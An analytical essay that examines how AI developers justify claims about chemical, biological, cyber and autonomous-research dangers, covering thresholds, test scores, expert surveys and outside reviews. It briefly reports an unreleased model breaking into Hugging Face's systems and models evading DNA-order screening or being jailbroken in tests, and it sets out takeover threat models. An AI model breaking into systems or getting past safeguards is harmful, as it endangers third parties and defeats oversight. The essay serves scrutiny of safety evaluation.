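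The verdicts could still have been right. But a test can show that a model is unable to help a novice only if the test is clearly easier than helping a novice and the model clearly fails it. Few tests meet both conditions. In 2024 OpenAI concluded that its o1-preview model couldn't meaningfully help novices, because making a weapon takes hands-on laboratory skill. It was still developing a laboratory test when it released the model, so it relied on three sets of multiple-choice questions. The model scored 81% on a set about errors in laboratory procedures, compared with about 79% for experts with internet access. OpenAI gave no human score for the second set. The model did clearly worse than experts on the third, about planning experiments with DNA (39% against 60%). But that test was designed to measure whether AI could assist professional biologists, so a model could fail it and still be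 very useful to a novice.

### What the STREAM standard asks for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is a checklist of what developers should publish about their chemical and biological tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote it after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. Most of its 28 items concern individual tests, such as how many questions there were, who marked the answers and how well human experts did.

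Under the two STREAM items that bear directly on top-level claims, a developer should state which test results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability and what would falsify its overall conclusion. It should also say whether it set those falsification conditions before testing. Other items cover whether staff disagreed about the results and how long they had to interpret them before the release. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could score full marks for clearly describing a bad test.

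Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to the reports on o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 (Opus 4 and Sonnet 4). They scored each test separately. OpenAI's best-reported test at least partly met 11 of the 20 items that applied to it, Anthropic's met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. None of the three reports gave concrete conditions that would falsify its conclusion.

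Missing details can change what a reader concludes. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it was somewhat better than they were. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and roughly level on the others. (The comparison is a little unfair to the experts, who took a harder version of one test.)

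OpenAI's report gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59%, on a set of virology questions, using a format in which the model picks a single correct answer. When SecureBio, which helped write the questions, tested both models in the harder format it recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Someone who read only OpenAI's report might have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

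Reed and colleagues accept that a developer may have good reasons to weigh all its evidence together instead of following a fixed rule. They ask only that it publish in advance an indicative list of results that would suggest a substantially higher risk, and the developer could revise this list later. Even such a list would have made the "on the cusp" claim much easier to check. If OpenAI had listed expert-level scores as a warning sign, it would have had to explain why o3's scores didn't put the model over the threshold.

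The scoring involved judgement, and all three authors had helped write the standard, but they sent their assessments to the companies and considered any objections before finalising them. The assessments covered only three reports, from companies that already published more than most. Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological threats but didn't publish the results, so outsiders couldn't score its testing.

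### From "not capable" to "safeguarded"

Developers soon stopped claiming that their best models lacked dangerous biological abilities. Anthropic gave Opus 4 stricter safeguards as a precaution in May 2025, and OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT agent in July. By the end of August, OpenAI had applied the stricter safeguards to GPT-5, Google DeepMind had said that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think might have dangerous abilities, and xAI had said the same of Grok 4. According to Stein-Perlman, all four companies now accepted that their strongest models might substantially help extremists, though not states, make biological weapons.

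A company can sensibly add safeguards before it knows whether a model is dangerous. But its conclusion about risk then depends on those safeguards, so it has to show that users can't get dangerous help through its products and that nobody can steal the model and run it without filters. Its claims about safeguards can be as vague as claims about what the model can do.

Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence that their filters were robust, though not a complete safety case. Google DeepMind had published almost nothing about its own. xAI said it had "deployed filters" without explaining what they were or how well they worked. It also said that even without the filters, Grok answered none of the harmful requests in its tests, and 1% of them after a jailbreak. Stein-Perlman doubted this because Grok didn't refuse direct questions about making a nerve agent, but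 he acknowledged that xAI might have deliberately aimed its safeguards at a narrower set of requests.

The claims about theft vary in how clearly they name the attacker. xAI claimed that its security would stop "a motivated non-state actor", which is specific enough to evaluate, and Stein-Perlman found it very implausible. OpenAI said it had "sufficiently minimized" the risk but didn't say which attackers it thought it could keep out.

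Anthropic claimed protection against organised criminals and corporate spies, among others. But on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, it changed its security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Stein-Perlman presumes that Anthropic couldn't have met the old standard in time. Anthropic's stated reason is that the danger comes from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, which a widely shared jailbreak is more likely to cause than theft. These explanations could both be true, but either way, the standard required less at release than it had two weeks earlier.

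### CB-1 and the two versions of CB-2

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, which covers known weapons, specifies an actor and a task but no baseline, and its only cut-off is that the model must "significantly help".

Anthropic has largely stopped trying to determine whether its models cross the CB-1 threshold. In July 2026, it wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether a model did. It treated Claude Opus 5 as having crossed the threshold because it already treated weaker models that way. Because the safeguards are on either way, the company considers the exact answer less important.

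Anthropic rated the risk that remains with safeguards in place "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, and "low but still not negligible" for Opus 5 in July. Both times it referred readers to its latest Risk Report, from February, for the reasons. That report had rated the risk "very low", so in July Anthropic cited it in support of a rating it didn't contain.

CB-2, for novel weapons, had one wording in April 2026, in version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and another from 26 May, when version 3.3 took effect:

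| | April 2026 | May 2026 | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs | More specific |
| Kind of help | "Significantly help" | "Functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise | Harder to meet |
| Task | Make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Develop a novel weapon, from design to deployment | More specific and harder to meet |
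| Harm | "Far beyond" Covid-19 | Comparable to Covid-19 or worse | Easier to meet |
| Baseline | None | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | More specific |
| Cut-off | None beyond "significantly" | Work that would otherwise require one of a small number (such as hundreds) of world-leading specialists | More specific and harder to meet |

The May wording makes the claim much easier to debate. Two biologists could disagree about whether a model "significantly helps" simply because they had different amounts of help in mind. Whether a team with the model could do without a world-leading specialist is a more specific question.

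The May rewording probably made CB-2 harder to cross in practice, although the new threshold is looser in some ways. A model that could replace a top specialist, but only for a weapon about as harmful as Covid-19, would cross the May threshold but not the April one. A model that saved an expert team years of work on a far more harmful weapon, without replacing any of the experts, would cross only the April threshold. Developers will probably build the second kind of model first, because helping experts is easier than replacing them.

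Anthropic said the change clarified what it had always meant. It also wrote that the arguments in its past system cards for why a model fell below the old threshold "would also work" for the new one. On a favourable reading, the company didn't change the threshold to get an existing model under it. Its earlier verdict on Claude Mythos Preview, for example, would have been the same under either wording.

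On an unfavourable reading, an argument that works equally well for two definitions with different actors, kinds of help and amounts of harm can't have depended much on the definition. Anthropic would then have been judging its models against a standard it hadn't written down.

Anthropic's reasons for its claim about Mythos Preview were that the model was limited in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and deciding which hypotheses to pursue. These are good reasons to think that the model couldn't replace a leading scientist, but weaker reasons to think that it couldn't significantly help a team that already had one, since the team could supply the judgement and leave the model to search the literature. The argument therefore fits the May wording better than the April wording under which Anthropic made it. This supports the company's statement that it had meant replacement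 all along, but it also means that anyone who took the April wording literally was mistaken about what Anthropic was ruling out.

### Mythos 5: significant uplift below the threshold

Two weeks after the new wording took effect, Anthropic published its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" and that the model did not cross CB-2.

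The May wording makes these statements compatible, because a model might make a weapons team much faster without doing the work of the rare specialist the team lacks.

Anthropic would have found the verdict much harder to defend under the April wording, because "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" is close to a paraphrase of "significantly help threat actors". It would have had to argue that the model didn't help with weapons far worse than Covid-19, or that it helped with only part of the work. Under the May wording, it only had to show that the model couldn't replace a specialist.

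The rewording also left a gap between the two thresholds. CB-1 covers people with basic training, and CB-2 now covers teams that would otherwise have to recruit a world-leading specialist. Neither clearly covers a team that already has the specialist and uses a model to work faster. Anthropic's April wording would have covered some of these teams, as would the threshold for state weapons programmes that it added in March 2025. In its card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic expected limited uplift to actors who couldn't already develop such weapons, but said it was uncertain how much the model might accelerate those with existing expertise. Those actors might be the most likely to succeed, so saying that a model "does not cross CB-2" leaves out an important part of the risk.

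If Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5 crossed CB-2, it might have had to admit publicly that its security fell short of what it recommends for the whole industry. Its policy requires it to discuss, as relevant, whether it meets the recommended standard for any threshold its models have crossed. For CB-2, the recommendation is that a developer make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to steal the model or reliably get past its safeguards. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels defined by RAND. The company's own plan for a model that crosses CB-2 is much more modest. It would extend its existing protections to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and share policy recommendations with governments.

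### How Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 stayed below CB-2

Anthropic argued that Opus 4.8 was no more capable than Mythos Preview, and that Opus 5 was no more capable than Mythos 5. It had already judged both earlier models to be below CB-2. It didn't run trials with human participants on Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, or ask experts to probe them for biological dangers.

The automated tests mostly supported the comparison for Opus 4.8. It scored below Mythos Preview on most measures, including the virology questions (47% versus 57%).

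For Opus 5, they didn't. Anthropic sets what it calls benchmarks of notable capability for its tests, and Opus 5 reached most of them:

| Test | Benchmark of notable capability | Result for Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| First long virology task | More than 0.80 | 0.802 |
| Second long virology task | More than 0.80 | 0.872 |
| Virology questions | Average expert score (22.1%) | 59% |
| Getting past the safety checks on DNA orders | Succeed for all 10 pathogens | Succeeded for 7 |
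| Designing RNA sequences | Better than 75% of human participants | Exceeded |
| Predicting how altered virus shells behave | Better than a specialised AI model | Exceeded |

Only the last two tests concern CB-2. The RNA test measures whether a model can find patterns in unfamiliar biological data and use them to design something new. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics had also given this test to 57 skilled people. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 at design and somewhat better at prediction. On the virus-shell test, Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5 under every condition.

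Anthropic had said in advance how it would interpret such results. It calls both tests "necessary but insufficient" indicators. A model that failed them would probably lack the abilities that CB-2 describes, but a model that passed might lack those abilities too. This is reasonable, since designing a short sequence on a computer is a small part of developing a weapon. But once a model has passed both tests, the argument that it remains below CB-2 has to rest on other evidence.

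For Opus 5, much of it came from a small experiment. Anthropic asked models to plan and run a 24-hour, $10,000 project to design 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 ran the project once and delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 ran it twice, with different settings, and got stuck checking its own work both times. One run produced 17 unranked designs after the model gave up on part of the goal, and the other produced nothing.

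Three runs are very weak evidence about which model is stronger. If the two models were equally good and exactly one of the three runs succeeded, there would be a one in three chance that it was the Mythos 5 run. Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't run the experiment at scale, but it did have some other evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger. When it gave both models eight graded attempts at the RNA test to learn from, Opus 5 did slightly worse than Mythos 5 on all but one measure.

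The weaknesses Anthropic found in Opus 5 also differ from those it found in Mythos Preview. Opus 5 spent too long on checks and put too much effort into unimportant details. A determined user might reduce these problems with better instructions or by breaking the project into smaller pieces, but a lack of scientific judgement would be harder to work around. Anthropic wrote that getting the most scientific help out of a model is difficult and error-prone, even for experienced researchers. That could mean that attackers will struggle to get this help, or that Anthropic's testers struggled to get it.

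Anthropic justified skipping the human trials and expert probing by saying that Opus 5 did not exceed Mythos 5's capabilities. But the automated tests had left that in doubt, and expert probing was one of the best ways to settle it. Anthropic had used lower scores to help show that Opus 4.8 was weaker than its predecessor, yet it did not conclude that Opus 5 was as strong as Mythos 5 when Opus 5 scored as high or higher. Its conclusion about Opus 5 may well be correct, because its staff had worked with both models and automated tests miss a lot, but that conclusion rests more on their judgement than on the published scores.

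These reports are much more detailed than those of spring 2025. Anthropic now describes how skilled the human participants were, how many attempts each model had and how much compute it could use. For Opus 5, it also reported the highest score from several versions of the model, which reduces the chance of underestimating it. The benchmarks show which scores Anthropic considers notable, but not which would change its verdict, since Opus 5 reached both CB-2 benchmarks and the verdict stayed the same.

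### The outside review of Mythos 5.1

For Claude Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, Anthropic did ask experts to probe the model, and again concluded that it was below CB-2. Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence agreed that the model was unlikely to cross the threshold. Their main objection was that the conclusion depended on the impressions of very few people. They thought fewer than ten experts might have taken part, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons.

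With so few experts, the result depends heavily on who is chosen. Suppose one expert in five would judge a model good enough to replace a specialist. There would be a 51% chance that none of three randomly chosen experts held that view (0.8³), and an 11% chance that none of ten did. Unanimity among three experts therefore doesn't rule out substantial disagreement among experts in general.

The reviewers also suspected that Anthropic hadn't brought out the model's full ability on the RNA test. The human participants had up to three hours. The model had two hours of computer time and a limit of one million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), which would cost about $50 at the public price for Fable 5.1. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the resources, and asked Anthropic to raise the model's limit or show how its score changes with a higher limit.

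A well-funded weapons team would spend more than the $50 limit. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the limit had lowered the model's score, but a higher score on one "necessary but insufficient" test would probably not have changed Anthropic's conclusion anyway.

The reviewers were most concerned that Anthropic hadn't reported any independent assessment of Mythos 5.1's biological and chemical abilities, although it had given outsiders a version of the model to examine for other risks, such as autonomous behaviour. The reviewers' own agreement with Anthropic's conclusion is a limited substitute, because they could check whether it followed from what Anthropic had published but couldn't question the company's experts or see what the model had told those experts. SecureBio had more access when it reviewed one of Anthropic's Risk Reports, and the reviewers wanted similar checks for every major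 release.

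## Claims about cyber attacks, and the phrase "cannot rule out"

Cyber ability is easier to test than biological ability, because a model can attack a simulated company network without hurting anybody, and the tester can see whether the attack succeeded. Developers could therefore define their cyber thresholds by what a model can do to a specified kind of target, but they have mostly used adjectives instead.

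### Words that need a cut-off

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two cyber thresholds. A model meets the High threshold if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" (systems with strengthened defences), or the discovery and use of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" (flaws that help a real attacker).

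A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" and develop working exploits (methods of attack that use those flaws). It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model at one of these levels "may pose heightened risk of severe harm" if it has no safeguards. The cyber category covers models that help someone develop, prepare or carry out an attack.

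| Threshold | Words that need a cut-off | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "removes existing bottlenecks" | How much faster or cheaper attacks must become |
| OpenAI, High | "reasonably hardened targets" | Which defences the target must have |
| OpenAI, High | "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | How useful a flaw must be to an attacker |
| OpenAI, Critical | "many hardened real-world critical systems" | How many systems, and which ones are critical |
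| OpenAI, Critical | "novel strategies" | How much an attack must differ from past ones |
| Google, Critical Capability Level | "heightened risk" | How much higher the risk must be |

OpenAI repeats both of its thresholds in its governance framework and calls them "measurable", although neither includes a number. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, while the governance framework includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. OpenAI therefore uses almost the same description of a model's abilities to warn of two very different amounts of harm.

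*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary, calls the High cyber threshold "pretty vague" and objects to its emphasis on automation, since AI could make human attackers far more effective before it automates their work. OpenAI's definition lists automation as just one way of removing bottlenecks, so OpenAI could rate a model High for helping human attackers this much, but the definition doesn't require it to.

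Google also sets alert thresholds, which should warn it before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level. If a model triggers an alert but staff judge that it is still "distant" from the level, Google may change the threshold. This is sensible if the original threshold was too low. But unless Google defines "distant", an outsider can't use an alert as evidence that the staff were wrong. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". That analysis matters a lot because Google treats any model that reaches none of its levels as an acceptable risk.

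### A score of 70% that wasn't "sufficient"

In spring 2025 OpenAI said its models were below High partly because they could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level capture-the-flag challenges (hacking puzzles). Deep Research, OpenAI's research agent, had scored 70% on these challenges without using the internet. OpenAI didn't say what score would be sufficient, and the claim's truth depends on whether the cut-off was, for example, 60% or 90%.

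As its other reason, OpenAI said its models couldn't complete realistic simulated attacks unless the testers gave them code for the solution. This claim was easier to check, because a single unaided success would have refuted it.

Readers can't work out the cut-off from later scores either. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI had replaced the puzzles in July and removed the trivial ones, so the drop from Deep Research's 70% to GPT-5's 27% doesn't mean that GPT-5 was worse. OpenAI described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as "very capable" in cybersecurity but below High, and used the same words for GPT-5.2-Codex.

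### What "cannot rule out" claims

With its next coding model, in February 2026, OpenAI stopped claiming to be below the threshold. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company lacked "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the High threshold but treated it as High because it couldn't rule that out.

Suppose a woman loses her wedding ring, and two vets each say they can't rule out that her cat swallowed it. One has seen a small round shadow on an X-ray, and the other doesn't own an X-ray machine. If the ring turns up behind the sofa, neither vet was wrong. She could refute a vet's statement only by showing that the vet already had evidence that the cat hadn't swallowed the ring, such as a clear X-ray, so the vet who has examined the cat less is harder to refute.

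The phrase also doesn't specify how likely the model is to be High. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is High, and is sure that any High model would pass its tests. If 30% of weaker models would also pass, passing raises the chance to about 45%. If 90% of weaker models would pass, it raises the chance only to about 22%. In both cases the developer can't rule out that the model is High.

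But a vet who keeps the cat overnight because of the shadow is acting sensibly, and if there is no ring, the mistake costs one night's fee. OpenAI similarly defends its use of the phrase as a safety margin. In February, OpenAI's use of the phrase led it to add monitoring for dangerous cyber requests and to require frequent users of the riskiest abilities to verify their identity. The phrase is easy to write, but a developer that has promised to act on it has a reason not to use it carelessly.

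### The tests behind the February decision

OpenAI also had a standard for when it could no longer rule out High. It had studied past cyber attacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. It chose a test for each skill and set a score that a High model would have to reach. A model that fell short on any test was below High, and one that passed all three might be High.

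| Test | What counts as success | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional hacking puzzles | At least one success in 12 attempts | Same as GPT-5.3-Codex | Same as GPT-5.2-Codex |
| CVE-Bench (flaws in web applications) | Average success rate over three attempts | 87% | 90% |
| Simulated networks | At least one success in 16 attempts | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |

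Under this rule, "cannot rule out" means that the model reached three particular scores, which is a claim outsiders could check. But the text of the card doesn't give those scores. It does give one for a biology test (36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile), so OpenAI doesn't always keep such scores private.

The missing numbers matter because OpenAI says GPT-5.2-Codex fell short of High on consistency, which it measures with CVE-Bench. The two models scored three percentage points apart on that test. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap was about three successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be luck. The evidence for a real difference is much stronger if OpenAI also judged consistency by the simulated networks, but readers can't tell which result led OpenAI to its conclusion.

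The rule could also miss a High model. A model is High if it can automate either whole attacks or the discovery and use of flaws, so one that was very good at finding flaws but inconsistent at everything else might meet that definition and still fail one of the tests. OpenAI answers that past attackers needed all three skills, but those attackers were mostly people, and a model might not need the same combination.

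Evidence against High didn't change the conclusion. Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI, found that the model solved none of the challenges in multi-stage scenarios. On Irregular's other challenges, the older GPT-5.2 Thinking did as well or better in all three categories, although Irregular ran the two models with different software. These results made it less likely that GPT-5.3-Codex was High but couldn't rule it out.

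OpenAI had said only that GPT-5.3-Codex might reach "high" for cybersecurity, but Fortune (2026) quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, as announcing it as "our first model that hits 'high'."

### How Astra became Critical

OpenAI used the phrase again on 7 August 2026, this time about Critical, its top threshold. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it hadn't yet released. The evidence was "preliminary evaluations" from the previous few days and expert opinion. OpenAI published no scores and didn't say which tests a Critical model would have to pass, so outsiders had much less to check than in February.

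The announcement still led OpenAI to pause internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, and to begin monitoring every use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The company also paused some training for two weeks, partly because another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

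It is less clear whether OpenAI did what its framework required. The April 2025 version required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards adequate for that level. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before it had such a model. On 18 August it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and some work on Astra had continued under the new controls.

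The framework lists three possible outcomes when OpenAI's safety advisers review a model: it has crossed the threshold, it hasn't, or they need more research. "Cannot rule out" is not one of them. In February, OpenAI treated the phrase as equivalent to crossing the threshold. Doing the same in August would presumably have required a halt, at least until OpenAI had specified the safeguards. The phrase therefore let OpenAI take serious precautions without saying whether the strictest rule applied.

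On 1 September OpenAI stopped hedging. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company wrote that the model "meets" the Critical threshold, and gave this evidence:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits for known flaws.
- OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a newer test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and used two previously unknown flaws along the way.
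- In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in one hardened browser and one hardened operating system, and turned them into working attacks.

This is a much better claim than the one in August, because it is about the model and a critic can dispute the evidence for it. But the threshold requires "many" critical systems, and OpenAI describes only a few. OpenAI doesn't explain why a few are enough, or which of the two definitions of Critical the model met.

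OpenAI's summary of the threshold is also easier to satisfy than the threshold. It says Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many "well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". It omits the requirements that the systems be critical and that the flaws cover all levels of severity. A model that needed occasional human help would fit the summary but not the threshold, which allows no human intervention. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, uses almost the same summary.

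Irregular also tested Astra. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, concludes that attackers using the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the abilities Irregular saw "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI says Astra broke into a hardened browser. Irregular's targets may have had stronger defences, or OpenAI's testers may have got more out of the model. Without a definition of "hardened", readers can't tell whether the two companies disagree about what Astra can do or only about what the word means.

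OpenAI acted cautiously by accepting stricter safeguards on evidence that might have been incomplete under a literal reading. But the same vague wording would let a developer decide that two systems are not "many" and classify a similar model below the threshold.

### Weaker than Mythos Preview

Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.8 as "substantially behind" Claude Mythos Preview in cyber ability. That doesn't show that Opus 4.8 is safe, because a model can be substantially less capable than Mythos Preview and still be capable enough to cause harm.

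The comparison with Mythos Preview is particularly weak here because Anthropic hadn't released that model to the general public. Opus 4.8 could therefore be far less capable and still give most people abilities they had never had before. Anthropic's Risk Reports don't cover cyber attacks, so they don't resolve this question.

A model that is clearly behind the best one may still be able to carry out much of a cyber attack. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested several models on a simulated 32-step attack that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. On average, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16, half the total.

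A comparison can also leave out a result that readers need. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 did "generally" better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks. Sonnet 3.7 had already succeeded on two of them. Readers could not tell from this comparison whether Opus 4 had succeeded on all three.

Even naming the stronger model may not set a fixed standard. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the April version (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). That difference alone could be luck. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still have an 18% chance of getting at least six of the nine successes. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10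 attempts. A developer that calls its model "behind Mythos Preview" should therefore say which version it means.

### Three successes in ten attempts

The April test led to a much more precise claim. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the whole simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The model had explicit instructions to attack, network access, and a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI concludes that it is "at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise ..." once somebody has gained network access.

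This conclusion specifies the kind of target and the conditions, and other testers with the same simulation could challenge it. If the true success rate is 30%, ten new attempts would all fail only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). Ten failures would suggest that the new testers had done something differently or that AISI had been lucky. The words "at least" are justified because the model was still improving as it approached the token limit.

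AISI's count is more informative than a simple pass. OpenAI counts a simulated network as solved if a model succeeds once in 16 attempts, so a model that succeeded three times would get the same result as one that succeeded every time. OpenAI's method is reasonable for ruling out an ability, since one success shows that the model has it. But attackers also care how often a model succeeds. With a 30% success rate, they have a 97% chance of getting through at least once if they can try ten times without consequences, but only a 30% chance if the first failure alerts somebody who locks them out.

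The simulation can't show which of these situations is closer to reality. AISI says the simulation had no active defenders, lacked security tools that real networks often have, and did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alerts. AISI therefore says it can't be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

AISI was just as careful in interpreting a failure. The April version couldn't complete the second simulation, which represents an industrial site. AISI pointed out that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test provided little evidence about whether it could attack the industrial part. The newer version succeeded a month later, which showed that this caution was justified.

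Ten attempts are also too few to measure the success rate well. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. A hundred more attempts would narrow the interval for this simulated network but wouldn't show how the model would do on a network with a different layout. Estimating the risk of real attacks would also require estimates of how many companies have networks this weak, how many attackers would get inside them, and how much damage those attackers would do.

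## Claims about autonomous AI research

Nobody can test whether a model could run an AI company's research as directly as they can test whether it can break into a simulated network. Research projects can take months, and much of the skill lies in choosing what to work on. Developers have therefore relied on short programming tasks, the opinions of their own staff and how fast their models are improving.

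The hazard is that AI could take over or greatly speed up the work of improving AI. Each model could help build a better successor in less time, until progress became too fast for people to understand or control the results. Anthropic worries that an authoritarian government that got ahead this way could gain lasting power over other countries, and that models with dangerous goals could pursue them with technology they had invented. In *When AI Builds AI*, Newman, Khan and colleagues write that some observers see AI companies' growing use of AI in research as evidence that full automation is coming, while others see it as "a mundane extension of existing software tools".

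### Thresholds with and without numbers

Anthropic describes the danger as AI that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's policy has since April 2026 had two criteria for AI research that are more specific, one about replacing researchers and the other about doubling the pace of progress. OpenAI and Google also have two thresholds each. The table paraphrases OpenAI's thresholds from April 2025 and Google's from September 2025.

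| Threshold | What would cross it | Speed-up required | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, substitution | A model that can substitute for the company's research staff | None stated | How many of the staff, and how senior |
| Anthropic, acceleration | A sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress because of AI | 2 times | How long "sustained" is, and how to measure the pace |
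| OpenAI, High | A model as useful as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | None stated | How much such an assistant would help |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | 5 times | What counts as a generation |
| Google, acceleration | AI progress substantially faster than in the past, because of AI | None stated | What "substantially" means |
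| Google, automation | A model that can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | None stated | How similar the cost must be |

An AI that tripled the pace of progress would cross Anthropic's acceleration threshold but fall well short of the speed-up in OpenAI's Critical threshold. So when two companies each report that a model is below its own threshold for automated research, they may be ruling out very different things.

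### From saturated tests to "very low"

In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was "very low". Its assessment began with automated tests, most of which no longer helped. The model reached or came close to the maximum score on most tasks in one set. On another set it scored 0.613, above Anthropic's "rule-out threshold" of 0.6. Anthropic had relied on the judgement of the person who designed the tests to set that threshold, and a model scoring below it would be weaker than an entry-level researcher.

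A model that passes that threshold could still be worse than a junior researcher, because the tasks were scaled-down versions of real projects. The test just can no longer show that it is worse. Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.6 solved about 21 of 45 hard programming problems, but didn't say what score it would have found worrying.

Anthropic asked 16 of its staff whether the model had a more than 50% chance of becoming a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. It reported that none of them thought so. They said the model couldn't manage its own work on a vague, week-long task and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. These comments are the most useful part of the survey because they describe weaknesses that somebody could look for in the next model.

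Anthropic then reasoned that a model that can't replace an entry-level researcher can't automate all of Anthropic's AI research. This is sound, since entry-level work is part of that research. Anthropic's next step was to treat AI research as an "early proxy" for research in every other key field. This is less secure, because it assumes that a model would automate AI research first, and the report doesn't explain why. The assumption may well be right, since AI companies understand their own work best and train their models heavily on programming. But Anthropic's list of key fields includes cyberwarfare, which also consists largely of programming.

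The claim was also stronger in the summary than in the body of the report. In the body, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was "not at (or very close to)" the point of fully automating research. In the summary, it wrote that the model was "far from" that point. If the model were moderately close, the first statement would be true and the second false.

### Why sixteen answers of "under 50%" don't add up to "very low"

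METR reviewed this argument and sent Anthropic its findings in April. According to its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the lowest answer staff could give to the main question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

Suppose a landlord asks sixteen tenants whether the boiler is more likely than not to break down this winter, and they all say no. They would say no whether they thought the chance was 40% or 0.1%. Knowing that the tenants don't expect a breakdown is not a good enough reason to cancel the repair contract.

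The sixteen staff were all estimating the chance of the same event, so their answers should be combined with something like an average. The average of sixteen numbers below 50% can be anything below 50%, which means that sixteen such answers are not much stronger than one. Multiplying 50% by itself sixteen times gives about 1 in 65,000, but that is the chance of sixteen independent coin flips all coming up heads.

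The risk of a catastrophe is lower than the chance that the model could replace a junior researcher, because other things would also have to go wrong. Suppose a model that could replace a junior researcher has a 5% chance of being able to automate AI research as a whole, and that this would have a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe. Somebody who thinks there is a 49% chance that the model could replace a junior researcher should then put the risk at about 1 in 400 (49% × 5% × 10%), and somebody who thinks the chance is 1% should put it at 1 in 20,000, even though both would have ticked the same box.

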